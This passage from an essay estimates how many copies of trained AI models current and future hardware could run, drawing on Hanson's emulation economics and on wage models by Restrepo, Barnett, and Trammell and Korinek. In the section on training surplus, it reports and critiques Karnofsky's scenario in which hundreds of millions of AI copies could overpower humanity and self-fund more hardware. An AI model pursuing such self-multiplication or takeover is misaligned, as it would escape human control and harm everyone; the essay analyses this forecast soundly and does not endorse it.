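Running each copy five times as fast cuts the total amount of thinking by a factor of 61. Hanson expected the speed-weighted population of emulations to be about the same at any speed up to a million times human speed, but for trained models on present hardware it depends heavily on the chosen speed. A user may still have good reason to choose a faster speed, because at the busier setting one request in ten took more than nine seconds to return its first token, compared with about 0.2 seconds at the quieter one.

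Emulations could get some of the same benefit if they were spurs of the same person. Copies made this morning would differ by only a few hours of experience, so they could share most of their stored connections. Models could lose part of the benefit if each copy learned on the job by changing its own weights, because a company would have to store those changes separately for every worker. Keeping the changes small would help, but a copy that had spent years learning one client's business might begin to resemble an emulation in how much separate storage it needed.

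Because memory matters so much, FLOP/s is an even worse measure of hardware for models than the basic formula suggests. The index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their processing speed. Li applied this index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Counting only FLOP/s would have missed more than half of the increase in the number of copies that could run.

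A 4.6-fold increase is also more than twice the yearly growth of the machine workforce in Hanson's model. However, that model describes steady growth in an economy full of machine workers, while the recent increase comes from a rush of investment that may slow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

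### A cost that keeps falling

Once engineers had simplified an emulation as far as they could without changing how the person thought, it would get cheaper to run only as hardware got cheaper. Developers don't have to preserve a trained model's inner workings, so they can also cut its running cost by training a smaller model to imitate it, using only a fraction of the weights for each token, or storing the weights as less precise numbers. Nobody knows how much such improvements can reduce the cost.

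Prices give some idea of how fast the cost of a copy has been falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores. Between 2025 and 2026, the price of using the same model fell by only about 10% a year, but the price of a given level of ability fell by about 52%. At that rate, a fixed budget buys roughly twice as many equally capable copies each year.

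Better algorithms account for only part of that decline. If hardware prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumed, cheaper hardware would account for a little under half of it. Changes in sellers' profits could account for some of the rest. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are used, because models may have seen some of the test questions during training. When Zhu left out the suspect benchmarks, the estimated rate of decline changed by about two-thirds.

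Zhu also found that the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length before answering, and their token use rose faster than the price per token fell. Someone who assumed a fixed number of tokens per worker would have counted more and more workers for the same money, even though it bought no more finished work. Population estimates based on tokens therefore need to be updated for how many tokens the latest models use per task, as well as for how many the hardware can produce.

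### The surplus that training leaves

The first emulation might use all of its builders' hardware, but one copy of a trained model is unlikely to use all of its developer's. Training takes far more computing than running one copy, so the hardware that trained the model can run a great many copies when training ends.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated how many in a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes, called *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wanted to show that AI systems might overpower humanity without being any cleverer than people, simply because there could be so many of them. He imagined that in around 2036 a developer would train a model able to do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training would take 10^30 FLOP and running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP/s. The same amount of computing could then run copies for a total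 of

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds = about 317 million years

So it could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compared this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. But the copies would never sleep, so they could work as many hours as about 1.4 billion people working 2,000 hours a year. He expected that the copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, which could quickly bring their number into the billions.

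The arithmetic is correct, but both inputs are very uncertain, and both come from comparisons with the brain. Karnofsky took them from the "biological anchors" report, a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. The report bases the computing needed to run a human-level model on estimates of the computing done by the brain. The method Karnofsky used for training then estimates how much computing it would take to train a neural network of roughly that size.

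Karnofsky assumed that running a copy would take about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. His training run was also about ten times the largest that anyone could afford in 2036 by the report's central estimate. With the central values for that year, the answer would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million. He chose the larger training run because, in his scenario, a smaller one would not have produced a human-level model. He also noted that the report's central assumptions about training would give more copies, but at a later date.

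A training run of 10^30 FLOP would fully occupy 32 million H100s for a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing has grown to the equivalent of about 20 million. If a human-level model needed only 10^28 FLOP to train but just as much computation to run, the training hardware could run 3 million copies for a year. The surplus therefore depends on training taking a lot of computation. If training took less than expected, human-level AI would arrive sooner but with fewer copies on the first day.

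It is possible to estimate the surplus without using the brain at all. A typical language model takes about 2 FLOP per active weight to produce a token, counting only the weights it uses for that token. Training takes about 6, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with N active weights trained on D tokens,

training computing / computing per token = 6ND / 2N = 3D

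The computing used to train a model can produce about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size. For a model trained on 50 trillion tokens, that is about 150 trillion. A person thinking 240,000 tokens a day for 250 days uses 60 million tokens a year, so the developer could run 2.5 million full-time workers for a year. If workers instead needed as many tokens as GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks, the developer could run only 75,000 to 750,000.

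Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies at human thinking speed would require training the model on about 28,000 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many as in this example. Developers are unlikely to find that much useful text. But they can also train a model by having it attempt problems and learn from its successful attempts, which uses a lot of computing without requiring more text. If human-level AI needs a huge amount of this practice, Karnofsky's figure could still be about right.

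Long reasoning, by contrast, would reduce the number of workers. The first model to match human experts might do so only by generating an enormous number of tokens for each task. It would then be expensive to run, and the hardware that trained it could run far fewer workers than we would expect from its training cost. That number could rise quickly afterwards as developers found ways to get the same results with less reasoning.

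Companies also don't leave their hardware idle between training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was already using about 44% of its computing to run models in 2025. If it had stopped all training and research and used everything to run GPT-5, its 7 million workers would have become about 16 million. That is a useful increase, but much less dramatic than going from one copy to 300 million. (It also assumes that OpenAI stopped serving its customers, who were using the original 7 million.)

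Those 7 million eight-hour workers would do as much work as 2.3 million copies running day and night, which is less than a hundredth of Karnofsky's 300 million. If OpenAI's capacity grew 4.6-fold every year, it would reach 300 million copies in a little over three years, even if each copy still needed as much hardware. By then the models might also be able to do many more kinds of work.

Some forecasts reach large numbers even sooner. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this on the size of the computing clusters that companies are likely to have by about 2027. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the equivalent of tens to hundreds of millions of human-speed workers, and the top of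 that range is similar to Karnofsky's estimate.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the near future of AI, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. Weighted by speed, that is 50 million. Each copy would produce 500 words a second, or around 670 tokens. That is about four times as fast as the Vera Rubin computer ran when handling five requests at once. Even at that slower speed, its total output was more than 98% lower than with 1,536 requests. A smaller model or hardware designed for speed could run faster, but a company that wanted the most work from its chips would probably run more copies at a lower speed.

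## Trained AI models: wages, ownership and demand for workers

Hardware limits how many copies of a trained model could run, but the number worth running depends on demand. In Hanson's analysis of emulations, pay falls to the rent on a worker's hardware, and recent economic models of AI reach a very similar result.

### Paying people what it costs to replace them

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, describes an economy in which computers can do all useful work, given enough computing power. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. For each kind of work,

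work done = L + Q / α

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the computing power assigned to it, and α is the computing power that matches one person. As computing power grows, wages converge to

wage = value of a unit of computing power × α

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, and an AI needs half a chip to do bookkeeping and 20 chips to negotiate with clients. Bookkeeping then pays $1 an hour and negotiating pays $40, so an accountant who can do both will negotiate. People end up doing whichever of their tasks costs the most to do by computer.

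Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy, delivering goods and doing science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. Any bottleneck work that only people did would become scarcer relative to everything else, and its price would rise until it was worth using computers to do it. Computers therefore eventually take on all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it pays less than the computing needed to replace them would cost.

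| | Hanson's simplest model | Restrepo |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | Rent on the hardware that runs one worker | Value of the computing power that replaces one worker |
| Kinds of work | One, which machines do as well as people | Many, each needing a different amount of computing |
| When machines take a job | When pay reaches the rent | When pay reaches the computing cost, if the software exists by then |
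| What stays scarce | Land and similar resources | Nothing except computing and labour |
| Long-run wages | Fall with the price of hardware | Level off |
| People's share of income | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

The wage condition is essentially the same in both models, but they differ on what happens to wages later. In Hanson's model, machine workers multiply faster than the factories and land they work with, so each new worker adds less output. In Restrepo's, doubling computing power eventually doubles output, so a unit of computing and the worker it could replace both keep their value. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, which fits Hanson's model better so far, although Restrepo also expects computing to lose value while it is scarce and does not estimate where the fall would stop.

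In the long run of Restrepo's model, better software doesn't necessarily reduce wages. If α halved for every kind of work, each unit of computing would produce twice as much and wages would stay the same. A worker's wage falls only if software for their job improves faster than software in general.

People's share of income could take years to shrink. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, eight billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, or 400 times the AI computing now in operation. If AI computing kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, it would match that total in a little over six years, and people's work would then earn at most half of all income. At 10^18 FLOP/s each, the top of Restrepo's range for the brain, matching the total would take more than 13 years.

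The path there depends on whether computing or software is the obstacle. For emulations, the obstacle would be the cost of computing, so they would take over work gradually as hardware got cheaper. For trained models, it is often software, and Restrepo finds that wages can then drop suddenly, especially when software becomes able to do the last task that only a particular group of workers could do.

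### When human pay falls and when it rises

In Restrepo's model, total wages end up higher than before AI. Otherwise, a group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI, work as they used to and earn more. This argument fails if the workers also need land or energy, because AI companies would compete with them for those resources.

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argues that such shortages could push wages below what a person needs to survive. His production function is a shorter version of Hanson's, with technology A, labour L and equipment K, which makes the wage

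wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

If a is 0.6 and nothing else changes, ten times as many workers would cut a $50,000 salary to about $20,000, and a thousand times as many would cut it to about $3,200. Barnett thinks AI workers could multiply much faster than equipment, since the world's computing power doubles every few years and nobody could double the US railway network that quickly.

AI would also help to build equipment and invent better technology, so Barnett thinks wages could hold up or rise for many years. He expects this to end because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, more workers would share the same land and energy. Pay would fall until it only just covered an AI worker's energy, and AI owners might then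 outbid farmers for land.

Barnett points out that comparative advantage would not prevent this. People can gain by specialising and trading even with AI that is better at everything, but that does not guarantee them enough to eat. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. People could still live well on investments, welfare or charity.

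Scarcity of land would probably lower wages very slowly at first. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts natural resources' share of income below 5%. If that share stayed at 5% while workers and equipment both grew a thousandfold, wages would fall by 29%. Wages would fall by 90% if both grew by a factor of 10^20. The share could rise a great deal if nothing can replace the scarce resource, but a shortage of equipment is the more immediate danger to wages.

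Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanlike robots to immigration. If the robots have the same skills as residents, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, some residents may lose, but residents' total pay rises because the two groups can specialise. This requires that land does not limit output.

Wages can also fall because machines compete with people for equipment. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, investors can put their money into robots or into tools for human workers. When robots improve, investors move money out of tools, and human workers produce less. If tools earn a third of the income in the human part of the economy, wages there are proportional to

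1 / √(robot efficiency)

so robots that are four times as productive halve human pay, unless human workers' own technology improves too.

Emulations are close to the worst case for human wages, since they have exactly the same skills as people. Trained models are still much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which leaves more room for both to gain. That advantage may be temporary. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise as automation spreads, then fall as it reaches the last tasks, but they caution that the size of the fall depends on quantities nobody can observe directly.

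### Workers nobody has to persuade

Emulations could refuse to be copied for too little pay, so Hanson made a Darwinian argument in 1994 that copies of those willing to accept less would come to outnumber the rest. The argument is unnecessary for trained models, because their owner decides how many copies to run and will run another whenever its work earns more than its computing costs. Hanson's conclusion that employers would keep adding copies until the last one barely covered its hardware therefore holds better for trained models than for emulations. Lawmakers could choose to restore something like a minimum wage by requiring companies to consider the welfare of AI systems.

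### A few owners instead of a thousand clans

Hanson's prediction of low wages depended on competition between emulations of about a thousand people. Only a few companies make the best trained models. A company can adjust its model in thousands of ways, but the versions will not undercut one another because they all belong to the same owner.

How much would this reduce the number of copies at work? In a standard model of competition, each of N equally good companies chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. The price is then

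price = running cost / (1 − 1 / (N × e))

where e measures how strongly demand responds to price. With e = 2, halving the price quadruples the number of copies that employers want, as in the more generous of the earlier demand examples.

| Companies | Price relative to running cost | Copies at work, relative to perfect competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 56% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 81% |
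| 1,000 | 1.0005 | 99.9% |

Five real competitors would therefore come fairly close to Hanson's thousand. So far the competition seems real. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes it as fierce, and a speaker in an Epoch AI discussion said developers have "so little moat", or lasting advantage, that someone soon releases a better model. Hanson's 2022 blog post *Foom Update* noted that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best.

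Even then, prices have to cover training as well as running costs, as in Hanson's wage formula. The calculation also assumes that the companies' models are interchangeable, and they often are not. Two models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly on a particular job. Suppose one model can audit a company's accounts using two chips, while its nearest rival needs ten to do it equally well. The first model's owner can charge almost five times its running cost before customers switch. If employers halve the number of copies they use whenever the price doubles, the owner will charge that much, and employers will use only about a fifth as many copies as they would if the price equaled the running cost.

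These differences also make a total headcount harder to interpret. A thousand copies of a model that is good at proofs and a thousand copies of one that is good at customer service are not equivalent to two thousand copies of either.

A shortage of useful work could reduce the number of copies at work from billions to millions. Market power could also reduce the number several-fold, but it is unlikely to have that large an effect.

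### Work that more copies cannot speed up

If design and paperwork make up 20% of the cost of a house, doing them for free makes the house 20% cheaper. A billion extra copies of the architect would not lower the cost further, because someone still has to lay the bricks. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, discussed on the podcast Justified Posteriors, applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, which divides production into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, output and wages level off however much AI there is. Good robots would raise the limit, but factories would have to build them, and each would need materials and power.

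Some customers will want a person to do the work. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI as work that people might keep even if machines could do it. Restrepo is less sure, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a team of superhuman ones were always available and never got tired. In Restrepo's model, a preference for human company raises the amount of computing needed to win the customer over. Either way, few copies would do this work while computing was expensive.

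Experiments often have to be run one after another. Trammell and Korinek consider the possibility that adding researchers speeds up progress only until it reaches some maximum rate. Near that maximum, another million researchers would barely speed it up.

They also estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now, and the chips' total capacity had been doubling roughly every ten months. But having the capacity to run 10 million virtual researchers doesn't imply that they would all find work.

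Imagine that all of them are available to laboratories that can run five million experiments a year. At a human researcher's cost of $100 an hour, each experiment justifies 40 hours of planning and analysis. AI researchers can do the same thinking for $2 an hour, the rent on one chip. If the amount of thinking worth buying doubles each time its price falls to a quarter, each experiment now justifies

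40 × √(100 / 2) = about 283 hours

A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, so the laboratories need

5 million × 283 / 8,760 = about 161,000 copies

This is 1.6% of what the hardware could run. With stronger demand, where the amount of thinking worth buying doubles each time its price halves, the laboratories would need 1.1 million copies, or 11%. Doubling the hardware would not change either number of copies unless it reduced the rent. At a rent of $1 an hour, the laboratories would need 228,000 copies, or 2.3 million with the stronger demand. To employ all 10 million at $2, they would have to run between 9 and 62 times as many experiments.

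I made up the number of experiments and the strength of demand. The leftover hardware could also do other work, such as mathematics or programming, so a forecast of the whole workforce would need to add up demand for every kind of work in this way. If the total exceeded what the hardware could run, rents would rise until some employers gave up. Demand for computing is growing faster than supply, so hardware is probably the tighter limit in 2026. That could easily reverse as computing becomes cheaper and more plentiful, and a hardware count would then overstate the number of workers by more every year.

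### Hanson on AI that is not an emulation

Hanson was already planning to study this kind of AI before his book about emulations came out. In a 2015 George Mason University proposal, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, he asked for funding for a three-year study of a scenario in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools and no single developer dominates. A budget listing Open Philanthropy as the sponsor totaled $264,525.

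He would start by collecting models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, and how productive it is at different tasks. Then he would describe near-human AI in the same terms and work out the social consequences. The proposal has no equivalent of the em headcount, which is sensible because a collection of software tools does not divide naturally into workers.

Hanson also expected a transition driven by AI software to be easier to forecast than one driven by emulations. A partial emulation has little economic value, so emulations would arrive abruptly, while AI software is useful long before it reaches human level. He was right that AI would be useful early, since companies were already paying for AI that could do only parts of a job. The idea of tools accumulating steadily fits what happened less well, because developers mostly trained large general models, and one model can now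 do work that would once have needed many separate programs.

Hanson was slow to see these models as rivals to emulation. In *Foom Update*, he called their range impressive but thought they were still far from replacing people in a substantial fraction of their work. He also thought they gave little evidence about whether emulations or some other advanced AI would come first. In *AI risk, again* (2023), he observed that models like ChatGPT had "spooked a great many". In a passage from that post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he still expected the next great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries" if past trends continued.

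Hanson's *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023) still presented the em scenario, in which fast emulations live in a subsistence economy that might begin in the next century. He compared emulations with language models in an undated interview. The interview's topics, listed in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, include reaching full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years, a timeline that looks much too slow after the progress of 2026.

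The interview also covers two ideas that bear on the number of workers. One is that chess and routine benchmarks poorly predict how AI will perform in the economy, which agrees with Epoch AI's recent tests on its own work. The other is that computing power grows exponentially while automation grows steadily. If so, each further step in automation takes far more hardware than the last, and the number of copies that could run rises much faster than the amount of work they take over. This pattern does not fit OpenAI's research in 2026, where agents improved quickly, but it may still fit the rest of the economy, where more of the work involves physical tasks, customers and waiting.
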